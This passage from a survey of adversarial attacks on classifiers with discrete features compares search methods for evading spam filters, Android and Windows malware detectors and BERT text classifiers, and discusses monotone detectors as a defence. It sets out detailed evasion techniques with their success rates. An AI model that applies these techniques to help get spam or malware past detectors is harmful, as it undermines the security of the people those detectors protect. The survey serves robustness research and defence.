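where πⱼ is the probability of value j, gⱼ is its noise and τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a feature keeps its value with probability 0.7 and changes with probability 0.3, and the noise happens to be 0.1 and 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the result is 61% of the old value and 39% of the new one. At 0.1, it is 98.9% and 1.1%, which is almost a real input. Low temperatures make the gradient noisier, and high ones feed the classifier mixtures that no real input resembles.

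Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, used this to train a second network that learns from many texts which positions to change and what to put there. Once trained, the network attacks a new text in one run, without evaluating the target. Their Greedy Attack instead masks each word in turn to find the important ones, then tries every replacement at the chosen positions. For a 326-word review with two changes and 500 possible replacements for each, that takes 1,326 evaluations of the target.

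"Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack: Generating Adversarial Examples for Discrete Data" tests both attacks on three networks, which rate film reviews, sort questions into ten topics, and sort news articles by reading single characters. The Greedy Attack was the most successful on all three, and changing five characters reduced the news classifier to the level of random guessing. On the film reviews, changing two words lowered the classifier's accuracy by 75% with the Greedy Attack and by 25% with the Gumbel Attack. The Gumbel Attack was the fastest method tested, even counting its training time, so its advantage is in attacking large numbers of texts.

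Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, optimise the probabilities separately for each input. Their attack maximises the classifier's average loss minus a penalty for exceeding the budget. It measures the size of the change by summing −log(probability of keeping the original value) over all features. This sum is close to the expected number of changes when the probabilities of change are small. For example, a 10% chance counts as 0.105 changes. But a 90% chance counts as 2.3 changes and a certain change as infinitely many, so the penalty pushes the probabilities of change away from 1. The attack therefore tries several budget settings, draws 100 inputs for each and succeeds if any of them is within the true budget and flips the label.

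They compared it with four searches that first pick influential features, using the classifier's loss or its gradient, and then look for the best values exhaustively or greedily. The table shows the results for a character-based news classifier when the attacker could change four characters.

| Attack | Labels flipped | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, then exhaustive | 83.1% | 19,160 s |
| Gradient, then exhaustive | 79.2% | 7,551 s |
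| Loss, then greedy | 74.5% | 15.7 s |
| Gradient, then greedy | 67.5% | 0.6 s |
| Probabilistic | 84.7% | 17.8 s |

The probabilistic attack's running time barely depends on the budget, so it can be slower than a search when few changes are allowed. On gene sequences, where each of the 60 features has only five possible values, the probabilistic attack took 3.3 seconds to flip 72% of labels with one change allowed. The search that combines the loss with exhaustive testing flipped the same percentage in 0.9 seconds.

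The exhaustive searches may be weaker than they should be. According to Xu, He and colleagues' count of evaluations, the loss-based searches test every possible single replacement, so with one change allowed they should find nearly every evasion that exists. But on the news articles, these searches flipped 41.2% of labels with one change, while the probabilistic attack flipped 46.3%.

### An attack designed for binary features

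Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW), a standard gradient method for images, minimises the L2 distance, which makes rounding especially harmful. Changing one feature by 1 and changing 100 features by 0.1 each both give an L2 distance of 1. Against a linear classifier with equal weights, the 100 small changes lower the score ten times as much, so the attack makes the small changes, and threshold rounding then removes all of them.

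Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, address this with a new rounding rule, prioritised rounding, and a new attack, σ-binary. Prioritised rounding starts from the original input and flips features one at a time, in order of how far the fractional attack moved them, ignoring any that moved less than a small threshold. It runs the classifier after each flip and stops as soon as the label changes. In the A, B, C example, the message is still flagged after A is flipped, but flipping B as well evades the classifier at a total cost of 10, compared with the optimum of 8.

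The rule was tested with two attacks, CW and σ-zero, on 3,104 malicious Android apps with 10,000 binary features. σ-zero tries to change as few features as possible. The table gives the share of apps that evaded four networks with no limit on the number of flips. "Older" is the better result from threshold or random rounding.

| Network | σ-zero, older | σ-zero, prioritised | CW, older | CW, prioritised |
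|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 100% | 49.5% | 100% |
| Trained on randomly rounded attacks | 78.6% | 86.0% | 26.1% | 68.4% |
| Trained on a mixture of attacks | 81.3% | 92.6% | 37.2% | 65.4% |
| Trained on a mixture, with a second detector | 69.9% | 79.6% | 8.3% | 36.8% |

Part of the gain from prioritised rounding comes from the extra information it gets by evaluating the classifier after every flip, which the older rules don't do.

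The σ-binary attack builds the rounding into the search. It minimises the classifier's raw score for "malicious" minus its raw score for "benign", plus a smooth count of the changed features:

(1/d) Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where δᵢ is the change to feature i, d is the number of features and σ is a small constant. With σ = 0.01, a change of 0.01 counts as about 0.01 features, a change of 0.1 as 0.5 and a full flip as 0.99. Many small changes therefore cost far more than under L2, and making a large change larger costs almost nothing. Each round of the attack works as follows:

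1. Compute the gradient of the whole objective, divide it by its largest entry and take a step. The steps get smaller as the attack goes on.
2. Cut the features off at 0 and 1, and cancel every change below a cut-off γ.
3. If the fractional input evades the classifier, raise γ, so that fewer changes survive the next round. If it doesn't, lower γ.
4. Apply prioritised rounding, and keep the result if it evades with fewer flips than any earlier one.
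5. Once the objective stops improving, shift the margin by which the fractional input has to pass the decision boundary, up or down depending on whether it currently evades.

The last step moves back and forth across the boundary to give the rounding rule new candidates, because the best fractional input may round badly. If a second detector checks for altered inputs, the objective includes a similar term for it, and an outer binary search sets that term's weight.

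With no limit on the number of flips, σ-binary evaded the four networks in the table for 100%, 99.5%, 96.6% and 94.6% of the apps. The next best attack evaded the last network for 79.9%. σ-binary's successful attacks on the ordinary network took a median of four flips.

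## How well does search work with scores or yes/no answers only?

The gradient methods in the previous section need access to the whole model. An attacker without that access can still query the classifier, which means sending it an input and observing the output. A score-based attacker gets a number for each query, while a label-only attacker learns only whether the classifier flagged the input.

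### Searching with labels only

Lowd and Meek named the label-only task the adversarial classifier reverse engineering problem. The attacker has an original input that the classifier flags, one that it passes, and a cost for every change. The attacker must find the lowest-cost evasion with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the classifier's description. Despite the name, the attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the classifier.

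No method can efficiently find the best evasion of every classifier from yes/no answers alone. Suppose a classifier passes only two inputs, one that the attacker already knows and one much closer to the original. Every other input gets the same answer, so the attacker can find the closer one only by luck or by trying an exponential number of inputs. Lowd and Meek therefore focus on simpler classifiers, mainly linear ones.

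Even with a linear classifier, it can be hard to tell which features matter. An attacker can show that a feature matters by finding a sign witness, a pair of inputs that differ only in that feature and get different labels. If a message passes but is flagged once "free" is added, the weight of "free" must be positive. To find a witness for at least one feature, the attacker takes a flagged input and changes its features one at a time to match a benign input. The label has to change along the way, so this takes at most one query per feature.

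Deciding whether a particular feature has a witness is NP-complete. Suppose a classifier has the weights 3, 5, 9 and 14 from the subset-sum example, a threshold of 18, and a fifth feature with a weight of 0.5. The fifth feature can change the label only if the weights of the other features that are on add up to exactly 18, since any other whole-number total is at least 1 away. No subset of the weights adds up to 18, so the fifth feature never changes the label. With a threshold of 17 it can, because 3 + 14 = 17. Deciding whether such a feature has a witness for any list of weights therefore means solving the subset-sum problem.

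An attacker who sees only labels can ignore a feature that has no witness, meaning no pair of inputs that differ only in that feature and get different labels. The attacker can therefore find a good attack without solving the hard problem of deciding whether each feature has a witness.

### Undoing and swapping changes

Lowd and Meek's attack on linear classifiers with on/off features starts from the known benign input and counts every difference from the original as a change. It then repeats two steps:

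1. Undo each change in turn, and leave it undone if the input still passes.
2. For every pair of remaining changes, undo both and make one new change instead. Keep the swap if the input still passes.

The attack stops when neither step succeeds. Each success removes one change, so with n features there are at most n successes, and a round of swaps takes fewer than n³ queries.

In the five-word filter from the first section, suppose every flip costs 1 and the known benign message contains only "meeting" and "regards" of the five words, so it differs from the original in all five features. Restoring "prize" and "free" gives a score of 3.3, which is still below the threshold of 4. Restoring "click" as well would raise the score to 4.8, so "click" stays deleted. Removing "regards" raises the score to 3.8, but also removing "meeting" would get the message flagged. The attacker can't undo either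 of the two remaining changes, deleting "click" and adding "meeting", on its own. Undoing both and deleting "prize" instead gives a score of 3.5, so the attack ends with one change, which is optimal.

The attack never ends with more than twice the minimum number of changes. Let G be the gap, and suppose that the best evasion makes m changes, the attacker's current one makes more than 2m, and the two share no changes.

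1. The m changes of the best evasion lower the score by at least G in total, so the strongest of them lowers it by at least G/m.
2. The attacker can no longer undo any single change. Every current change therefore lowers the score, and leaving out any one of them makes the total fall less than G.
3. Set one current change aside and choose 2m of the others. Together they lower the score by less than G. If the attacker divides them into m pairs, at least one pair lowers it by less than G/m.
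4. Swapping that pair for the strongest change of the best evasion loses less than G/m and gains at least G/m, so the input still passes.

The second step of the attack would have found this swap, so the attack could not have stopped. Changes that the two evasions share do not affect the argument, because they lower both scores equally.

The attack can come close to this limit. Suppose the gap is 190, ten flips lower the score by 19 each, and nineteen others lower it by 10 each. An attacker who has made the nineteen smaller flips can't undo one, because the score would then fall by only 180, or swap two for a larger one, because it would fall by only 189. The attack ends with 19 flips when 10 would be enough. Trying swaps of three flips for two would fix this case and, by the same argument, lower the general limit to about 1.5, but it would take far more queries.

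### The spam test

Lowd and Meek tried an optimised version on their two spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, both linear. The filters had almost 290,000 features, but the attacker could use only a list of words that a spammer might guess: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common English words in the training mail, or 1,000 random ones. Each added or removed word cost 1. The table gives medians over 1,000 runs for each combination. "Ratio" is the attack's cost divided by the true minimum, which Lowd and Meek computed from the filter's weights by sorting.

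| Filter | Word list | Words changed | Ratio | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | common | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | random | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | common | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| Maximum entropy | random | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

The worst ratio in any run was 1.5, well below the guaranteed limit of 2. The number of queries varied much more, and one run against the naive Bayes filter took almost 6.5 million. The maximum entropy filter had more large weights, so evading it took fewer words and left fewer changes to test. Spreading the weights raises both the minimal evasion cost and the number of queries.

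These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker didn't find a witness for any feature. While looking for witnesses, the attacker could change only words in the bodies of the two starting messages, and other features sometimes decided the label. Lowd and Meek expect that a real spammer would usually succeed by starting from a different pair of messages.

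The optimised version saves queries by never retesting a change that has already failed, and by testing about n pairs of changes instead of all n²/2. Fewer pairs are enough because the proof needs only one pair that lowers the score by no more than the average, and any division of the changes into pairs contains at least one.

### What the guarantee covers

Li and Vorobeychik summarise these results too broadly in two places. They write that the attack comes within a factor of two for a weighted L1 distance, in which features can have different costs. Lowd and Meek prove this only for equal costs, and it is false for unequal ones. In the five-word filter with its original costs, deleting "prize" costs 5, while deleting "free" and "click" costs 2. If the known benign message differs from the original only in lacking "prize", the attacker can't undo that change and has no pair of changes to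 swap. The attack then stops at a cost of 5, which is more than twice the cost of deleting the other two words. The ratio grows without limit as the cost of "prize" rises.

Li and Vorobeychik also describe the reverse engineering problem as NP-hard for linear classifiers with binary features. Lowd and Meek's proof shows that it is hard to decide whether a given feature ever affects the label, not that it is hard to find the lowest-cost evasion of a known linear classifier. When all flips have equal cost, an attacker who knows the weights can find that evasion by sorting the flips by their effect on the score. Dalvi and colleagues showed that the problem is hard for unequal costs by a reduction from knapsack.

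### The same search with continuous features

A classifier whose flagged or benign inputs form a convex set is much easier to evade when features are real-valued. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) explain in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* how an attacker who sees only labels can evade such a classifier, even if changes to different features are weighted differently.

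If the flagged set is convex, the attacker can test whether any evasion costs C or less. The inputs within weighted L1 cost C of the original form a diamond-shaped region with 2D corners, where D is the number of features. Each corner changes a single feature as far as cost C allows. If the classifier flags every corner, it must flag the whole region because the flagged set is convex, so the minimum cost is above C. If any corner passes, the minimum is at most C. The attacker repeats this test in a binary search over C. With 1,000 features and a minimum known to lie between 1 and 100, nine rounds of up to 2,000 queries each find an evasion within 1% of the optimum.

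An on/off feature can only flip, so it can't move as far as the budget allows. Most evasions therefore combine several flips, and testing features one at a time no longer shows whether an evasion exists within a given budget.

If the benign set is convex, the attacker can take random steps inside it and repeatedly cut away the part farther from the original. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes on the order of D⁵ queries for D features, which is polynomial but impractical for 1,000 features. The method also relies on fractional values. Suppose the benign set is a narrow tube joining two on/off inputs, one near the original and one far from it. An attacker who can use fractional values can move along the tube from the far end to the near one. With on/off features, only the two ends are possible inputs, which gives Lowd and Meek's example of a classifier that labels only two inputs benign.

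The result for continuous features also depends on the distance measure. For a convex flagged set, finding an evasion close to the minimum L2 distance can take exponentially many queries.

### What a score adds

A numerical score makes a linear filter much easier to evade. The attacker queries the original message, then adds or removes each listed word in turn and records how much the score changes, which reveals every weight. With a list of 1,000 words, this takes 1,001 queries. Sorting the words by weight then gives the smallest set of changes that evades the filter, if all changes count equally. With only yes/no answers, Lowd and Meek's attacker needed a median of at least 9,000 queries on lists of that length and usually made slightly more changes than necessary.

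For non-linear classifiers, the effects of flipping features one at a time don't determine the effect of flipping several together, so attackers use heuristic search. Li and Vorobeychik's method, coordinate greedy, tries to minimize the classifier's score plus a penalty for the changes made. It picks a feature at random, gives it the value that lowers this total most, and repeats until the total stops falling. For an on/off feature, each step takes one new query.

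The search can end in a local optimum, an input that no single change improves, so Li and Vorobeychik restart it from many random inputs and keep the best result. If each start reaches the global optimum with probability q, L independent starts all miss it with probability (1 − q)ᴸ. With q = 0.3, ten starts all miss it less than 3% of the time.

The value of q depends on how features interact. Suppose a filter adds 3 points if a message contains any of a group of words, the original contains all of them, and deleting the whole group is worth the cost. With two words in the group, half of all random starts lead to the optimum. With ten words, only one start in 512 does, because coordinate greedy lowers the cost by putting deleted words back whenever at least two of the group are present. Ten random starts would then find the optimum only about 2% of the time.

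Li and Vorobeychik measured how often the search with L restarts returns a suboptimal answer. They report that this rate, p_L, falls to zero "remarkably fast" as L grows, so that relatively few restarts are enough. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, had found the same for several learning algorithms, with both binary and continuous features. The measured rate is too low when the best answer from many restarts stands in for the true optimum and every restart misses that optimum. Li and Vorobeychik also warn that in general the number of restarts needed can be exponential.

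The search's failure rate matters to a defender who retrains the classifier on the attacks the search finds. Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on the errors that an optimal attacker could cause after retraining, and the bound is higher when the search sometimes misses the best attack. If it does so for 1% of 1,000 malicious examples, the bound rises by about 19 errors, at 95% confidence.

### Beam, genetic and swarm search compared

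Much of the work on score-based search concerns text, where each word has a list of permitted replacements. New attacks often came with a new list as well, so a higher success rate could reflect looser rules instead of better search. To separate the two, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, ran several search algorithms with the same replacements and the same limits on meaning and grammar:

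- Plain greedy search tests every replacement of every word, keeps the best one and repeats.
- Beam search, which HotFlip also uses, does the same for the best b partial attacks.
- Ranked search first measures each word's importance, for example by deleting it and noting how the score changes. It then goes through the words once in that order, choosing the best replacement for each.
- A genetic algorithm keeps a population of 60 altered texts. In each of up to 20 rounds it mixes pairs of texts, favouring those with better scores, and improves one random word in each result.
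- Particle swarm optimisation also keeps 60 texts for up to 20 rounds. It mixes each one with the best version of itself so far and with the best text that any member of the swarm has found.

For a text of W words, the number of queries grows with W² in greedy and beam search and with W in ranked search. The table shows results against BERT, a transformer language model, with replacement words taken from the WordNet dictionary. The film reviews are a sentence or two long, and the business reviews are much longer. Query counts are averages over successful attacks.

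| Search | Film reviews, labels flipped | Queries | Business reviews, labels flipped | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 53.4% | 24 | 53.9% | 118 |
| Ranked by deletion | 54.0% | 40 | 54.3% | 238 |
| Greedy | 59.4% | 69 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam, b = 8 | 65.8% | 303 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic | 65.6% | 1,063 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 65.4% | 2,078 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

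The swarm needed 6.3 times as many queries as beam search on average across the tests, even excluding one extreme case, and its success rate was only 1.2% higher. The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 settings and flipped more labels in only one.

The choice of permitted replacements mattered more than the choice of search algorithm. On the business reviews, plain greedy search flipped 39.5% of BERT's labels with replacements from a table of similar words and 93.2% with replacements from the HowNet dictionary. With the same replacements, switching algorithms changed the rate on that task by at most about 24 percentage points.

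Ranked search also makes larger changes. On business reviews where every method succeeded, using WordNet replacements, ranking by deletion altered 9.4% of the words, plain greedy search 4.8% and beam search 4.5%. An attacker who only wants to evade the classifier might accept the larger changes to save queries, but 9.4% is at least about twice the smallest change needed, because beam search's 4.5% is only an upper bound on that minimum.

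When Yoo and colleagues limited the number of queries, ranked search did better than greedy and beam search at low limits on both kinds of review, but they overtook it at higher limits. At the very lowest limits, changing words in random order did better than ranked search because it used no queries to measure each word's importance. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranked search for long texts or limited time, and beam search or particle swarms otherwise.

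Plain greedy search usually came within a few points of beam search. Yoo and colleagues suggest from this that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular. But greedy search would also come close if the attacks needed only one or two changes, because it then does well on any classifier.

### Bandit search

Bao and colleagues call their bandit search, which the section on greedy attacks introduced, FEAT. It divides a limited number of trials among a shortlist of features, and the reward of a trial is how far the change moves the classifier towards a wrong label. At each step the attacker picks the feature with the highest value of

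average reward + √(α · variance · ln t / tᵢ) + ln t / tᵢ,

where t is the number of trials so far, tᵢ is how many of them changed feature i, and α sets how much to explore. The last two terms favour features with few trials. Suppose one feature has an average reward of 0.30 after five trials and another has 0.25 after one, with no variance. The formula gives 0.66 for the first and 2.04 for the second, so the attacker tries the second again.

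FEAT makes its shortlist with gradients, so it needs access to the whole model. A version called FEAT-B picks the shortlist at random and needs only scores. The table compares both with the full greedy search described earlier, which also needs only scores. Each cell gives the average number of queries and the share of labels flipped. The query counts don't include FEAT's gradient computations.

| Data | Full greedy | FEAT-B, random shortlist | FEAT, gradient shortlist |
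|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 24,000 (97%) | 2,057 (90%) | 887 (97%) |
| Intrusion reports | 37,000 (80%) | 2,500 (74%) | 111 (92%) |
| Malware reports, on/off features | 213,256 (88%) | 9,959 (87%) | 5,923 (91%) |
| Health records | 58,000 (84%) | 7,108 (94%) | 20 (94%) |

A score-only attacker thus used 88% to 95% fewer queries, and its success rate fell by at most 7 points. On the health records its success rate rose by 10 points, perhaps because full greedy search ran out of time. FEAT-B probably fell behind FEAT on the other three datasets because a random shortlist can leave out the features that matter most.

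Bao and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the bandit loses by trying inferior features. The proof assumes a feature's reward doesn't drift, but changing one feature can alter the effect of the next. They restart the bandit with a new shortlist after a number of steps equal to a third of the budget, and they acknowledge having only experimental evidence that rewards stay steady enough in between. The proof also gives no limit on how many changes the attack makes compared with the minimum.

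### Bayesian optimisation

Another way to save queries is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all the scores seen so far. The model predicts a score for every untried input and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The attacker queries the input with the largest expected improvement, updates the model and repeats. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) adapted this method to text and proteins.

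The model predicts similar scores for similar inputs. To compute the similarity of two inputs, it starts at 1 and multiplies by exp(−1/βᵢ) for each position i where they differ. The attack estimates each βᵢ from the query results. If β is 0.5 at one position and 10 at another, a difference at the first multiplies the similarity by 0.14 and a difference at the second by 0.90, so the first position matters much more. Ranked search fixes the importance of each word at the start, while this attack improves its estimates with every query.

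The time needed to fit the model grows with the cube of the number of queries. Lee and colleagues limit this by working on blocks of 40 words, most important first, and fitting the model to a varied selection of past queries. Once an input evades the classifier, a further stage reduces the number of changes. Each new candidate undoes two changes and then alters at most one position. These candidates include Lowd and Meek's swaps of two changes for one, but here the model chooses which swaps to test. The stage ends when a set number of queries, between 20 and 200, brings no improvement.

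Lee and colleagues compared their attack with each earlier one, using that attack's replacement words and query budget. The table shows results against BERT, with the earlier attack's figure first and the new attack's second. PWWS and TextFooler are ranked searches.

| Task | Earlier attack | Labels flipped | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | PWWS | 57.1% / 77.4% | 18.3% / 17.8% | 367 / 217 |
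| News topics | TextFooler | 84.7% / 96.0% | 24.9% / 18.9% | 346 / 154 |
| News topics | Particle swarm | 67.2% / 70.8% | 21.2% / 15.5% | 65,860 / 5,176 |
| Long film reviews | PWWS | 97.6% / 99.6% | 4.5% / 4.1% | 1,672 / 449 |
| Long film reviews | Particle swarm | 100% / 100% | 3.8% / 3.3% | 113,343 / 352 |

The share of words changed is averaged over successful attacks only, so an attack that also succeeds on harder texts can look worse than it is. On the 262 news texts where both PWWS and the Bayesian attack succeeded, PWWS changed 17.8% of the words and the Bayesian attack changed 14.0%, a much wider gap than in the table. On proteins, which are sequences of amino acids, the Bayesian attack made a classifier confuse enzymes with other proteins in 99.8% of cases, using 285 queries on average. TextFooler succeeded in 83.8% of cases, using 619 queries on average.

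Part of the Bayesian attack's advantage over ranked search is that it can reach more inputs. For a text of 40 words with five options each, counting the original word, ranked search can test at most 161 texts, while the Bayesian attack chooses among 5⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁷. Beam search also explores combinations that ranked search never reaches, and Yoo and colleagues found it stronger than ranked search at large query budgets. Lee and colleagues compared their attack with ranked searches and particle swarms but not with beam search, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from the statistical model.

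## What do limits on the allowed changes do to the difficulty?

Most of the attacks so far could flip any feature. Real inputs allow only some changes, because a message has to keep its meaning, a program has to keep running, and changing one feature often changes others. Some limits don't affect the search much. If a few flips are forbidden, the attacker drops them from the list and sorts the rest as before. But limits that link one change to another can make even the simplest case, a linear classifier with equal costs, NP-hard. Limits can also make evasion impossible.

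### Changes that exclude each other

Suppose each word in a message has a weight of 1, and the attacker has to lower the score by k points. Without limits, deleting any k words works. Now suppose that some pairs of words carry the same information, so the attacker can delete either word but not both. In a graph with a point for each word and a line joining each such pair, the attacker can succeed by deleting k words exactly when there are k points with no lines between them. Such a set of points is called an independent set, and deciding whether a graph has one of size k is NP-hard.

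If five words form a ring in which each conflicts with its two neighbours, the attacker can delete at most two of them. They can easily close a gap of 2 but cannot close a gap of 3, which any three deletions would close if there were no conflicts.

Unlike the knapsack problem with unequal costs, this problem is strongly NP-hard, because every weight is 1. *Knapsack Problems* (2016) uses the same reduction, with one constraint per line, to show that knapsack problems with many constraints have no pseudo-polynomial algorithm unless P = NP. David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that guaranteeing any fixed share of the largest independent set is also NP-hard, so no fast attack can guarantee any fixed share of the largest possible fall in score unless P = NP.

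The difficulty depends on the pattern of conflicts. The rule that a feature can take only one value at a time also creates conflicts, but these form separate groups in which every pair is excluded, and Dalvi and colleagues' dynamic program handles them easily. More generally, *Counting and Enumerating Independent Sets with Applications to Knapsack Problems* (2017) notes that a pseudo-polynomial algorithm exists when the conflict graph is chordal, meaning that every ring of four or more points has a line joining two points that are not neighbours on the ring. The ring of five words has no such line, so this result does not cover it.

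Solvers also work well on many irregular patterns of conflicts. *On Solving the Knapsack Problem with Conflicts* (Montemanni and Smith, 2025) tested a free constraint solver from Google on 4,320 problems with up to 1,000 items, in which 10% to 90% of all pairs conflicted. In evasion terms, the items are flips, their profits are score reductions and the capacity is the budget. The solver found a provably optimal answer to every problem, in just over a second on average. Problems with few conflicts were sometimes harder. In one group of ten problems with 500 items and 5% of pairs in conflict, no method found a provably optimal answer to any of them within ten minutes, although the solver's answers were within 3% of its proven bound on average.

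### Changes that require other changes

One change can also force another. Adding an unsubscribe link might lower a spam score by 3 points, but it also adds a web address, which might raise the score by 2. With a linear classifier and no limit on how much the attacker changes, the attacker can still find the best combination quickly. Jean-Claude Picard showed in 1976 how to turn this kind of selection into a network flow problem, which can be solved in polynomial time.

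A budget makes the problem NP-hard, because solving it would also solve the NP-hard problem of finding a clique, a set of points in a graph that are all joined to one another. For any graph, each point becomes a feature that uses one unit of the budget and doesn't affect the score. Each line becomes a feature that uses none of the budget, lowers the score by 1 and requires the features for both of its ends. Among k points there are at most k(k − 1)/2 lines, and only a clique has that many. An attacker with a budget of k can therefore lower the score by k(k − 1)/2 exactly when the graph contains a clique of k points.

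### When the attacker can only add

Malware authors can add code to a program much more easily than they can remove it, because removal may break the program. Researchers therefore often let a simulated attacker switch features on but not off. This limit alone doesn't make it easy to decide whether evasion is possible, because in the tree ensembles built from 3-SAT formulas, an attacker who starts with every feature off can still reach every input by adding features.

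Evasion becomes impossible if the score also never falls when a feature is added. Every input the attacker can reach then scores at least as high as the original, so if the classifier flags the original, it flags all of them. A classifier with this property is called monotone. A linear classifier with on/off features is monotone if none of its weights is negative. The five-word filter is not monotone because "meeting" and "regards" have negative weights.

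If the attacker can also delete features, a monotone classifier is open to evasion. Checking whether any evasion exists is easy, because the attacker only has to delete everything that can be deleted and run the classifier once. If one exists, the attacker can then restore the features one at a time, keeping each one that doesn't trigger the flag, to get an evasion in which no single deletion can be undone. Finding the smallest evasion is still NP-hard, because the lists of two-word rules that encode vertex cover are monotone.

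Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state the condition for real programs. Given a fixed set of transformations that an attacker can apply, a detector is certifiably robust if no transformation lowers any feature and the classifier is monotone in the features. The guarantee requires both parts, and the first fails for some common features. For example, the proportion of a file made up of a certain byte falls when the attacker adds other bytes.

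Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitable features. Their proof assumes that a permitted change never lowers a robust detector's score, but their definition requires only that the label stays the same. Ordering programs by label instead of score repairs the proof. The suitable feature is then the detector's own verdict, so the theorem does not help find features from which to build a detector.

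ERDALT tries to learn features that an attacker can't lower, using examples of attacks. If an attacker replaces a call to a function named CreateFile with a call to an equivalent function, the count of CreateFile calls falls by 1 and the count of calls to the other function rises by 1. Neither count is safe alone, but their sum doesn't change. ERDALT learns weighted sums that no known transformation lowers, then feeds them to a monotone network. Because the sums are linear, a sequence of known transformations can't lower them either. The guarantee covers only transformations in the training examples.

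### What monotone classifiers cost

A monotone detector can't treat the presence of any feature as evidence that a program is benign, because an attacker could add that feature. Gimenez and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction on AUC and robustness for Windows programs. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious program above a random benign one. Robustness is the share of 200 detected malicious programs that the detector still caught under all eight automated attacks.

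| Features | Boosted trees: AUC | Robustness | Monotone boosted trees: AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen by hand as hard to lower | 92.3% | 99.0% | 76.2% | 100% |
| Standard set of several thousand | 97.5% | 75.0% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Those in the standard set that no example attack lowered | 93.8% | 100% | 86.7% | 100% |

On the standard features, the monotone trees were slightly easier to evade than the ordinary ones, because the attacks could lower some of the features. ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% and a robustness of 96.0% on these features, compared with 91.6% and 82.0% for an ordinary neural network. The 100% figures for ordinary trees show only that these eight attacks failed, with a limit of 60 seconds each. The monotone trees on hand-picked features, however, are proven robust to the transformations the researchers considered.

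Herzog and colleagues found a similar effect on Android apps. Attackers who could add up to 100 groups of features never evaded a monotone detector, while the strongest attack on the ordinary versions succeeded for 96.5% to 100% of the malware those versions had detected.

| Detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 |
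| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 |

The network has to be monotone from input to output. When Herzog and colleagues made only the last layer's weights non-negative in DeepDrebin, the attack still succeeded every time and the F1 score fell to 17.5. Their own design, MalSets, leaves most of the network unconstrained. It converts each feature of an app into a list of numbers, takes the largest number in each position across all the features, and adds up these maxima with non-negative weights. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the sum can't fall.

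Some of the accuracy lost by making a detector monotone is unavoidable. If a benign app has every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector must score the benign app at least as high, so the detector can't flag the malware without flagging the benign app too. Herzog and colleagues put the share of malware in this position at 32% when the detector uses only a fixed list of 10,000 features and at 3% when it uses every feature string, so a more detailed description of each app reduces the loss.

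Microsoft added monotone logistic regression models to its Defender cloud service in late 2018, and reports that they detect less malware overall than the unconstrained model. Monotone models also offer no guarantee against an attacker who can remove features. In tests on malicious PDF files, *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) found that monotone classifiers had the best certified accuracy against insertions, but that models trained against both insertions and deletions were more robust to unrestricted attacks.

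### Swapping one feature for another

Some limits are looser than a distance suggests. A spammer who replaces "money" with "cash" has changed two features, but the message means the same. In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, proposed a cost that takes this into account. Every feature i belongs to a group Fᵢ of features that can stand in for it, and the cost is

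c(x, x′) = Σᵢ min aᵢ|x′ⱼ − xᵢ|, where the minimum is over the features j in Fᵢ that the attacker changed.

A feature adds nothing to the cost if its group hasn't changed. If "money" and "cash" form a group and each has a cost of 1, deleting "money" costs 1. Replacing "money" with "cash" costs 0, because the new word takes its place. The ordinary distance for the same swap is 2.

In the five-word filter, deleting "prize" costs 5. Suppose "reward" is an equivalent word that the filter doesn't list, and the attacker can substitute it for "prize" at zero cost. The score then falls by 3, which is more than the gap of 2.5, so the minimal evasion cost drops from 2 to 0. Allowing such swaps doesn't necessarily make the search harder. If no word belongs to two groups of equivalent words and the message uses one word from each group, each group acts like a single feature with several values.

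The example also shows why dropping features is risky. Filters usually keep only the features that best separate the classes in the training data, and an attacker can use the dropped ones as substitutes. Li and Vorobeychik tested this with naive Bayes, a linear SVM, a nonlinear SVM and a neural network. One of their three datasets was the Enron email collection, with 3,172 training and 2,000 test emails, half of them spam. They started from 3,000 features and trained filters on the best 5 to 1,000 of them.

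On unaltered email, the error stopped falling after a certain number of features, and a designer would normally stop adding features there. Under attack, the filters needed more features to reach their lowest error. When much of the mail was malicious, evasion could account for most of the remaining error. Allowing substitutions of up to two letters within a word strengthened the effect, and larger groups of equivalents strengthened it further.

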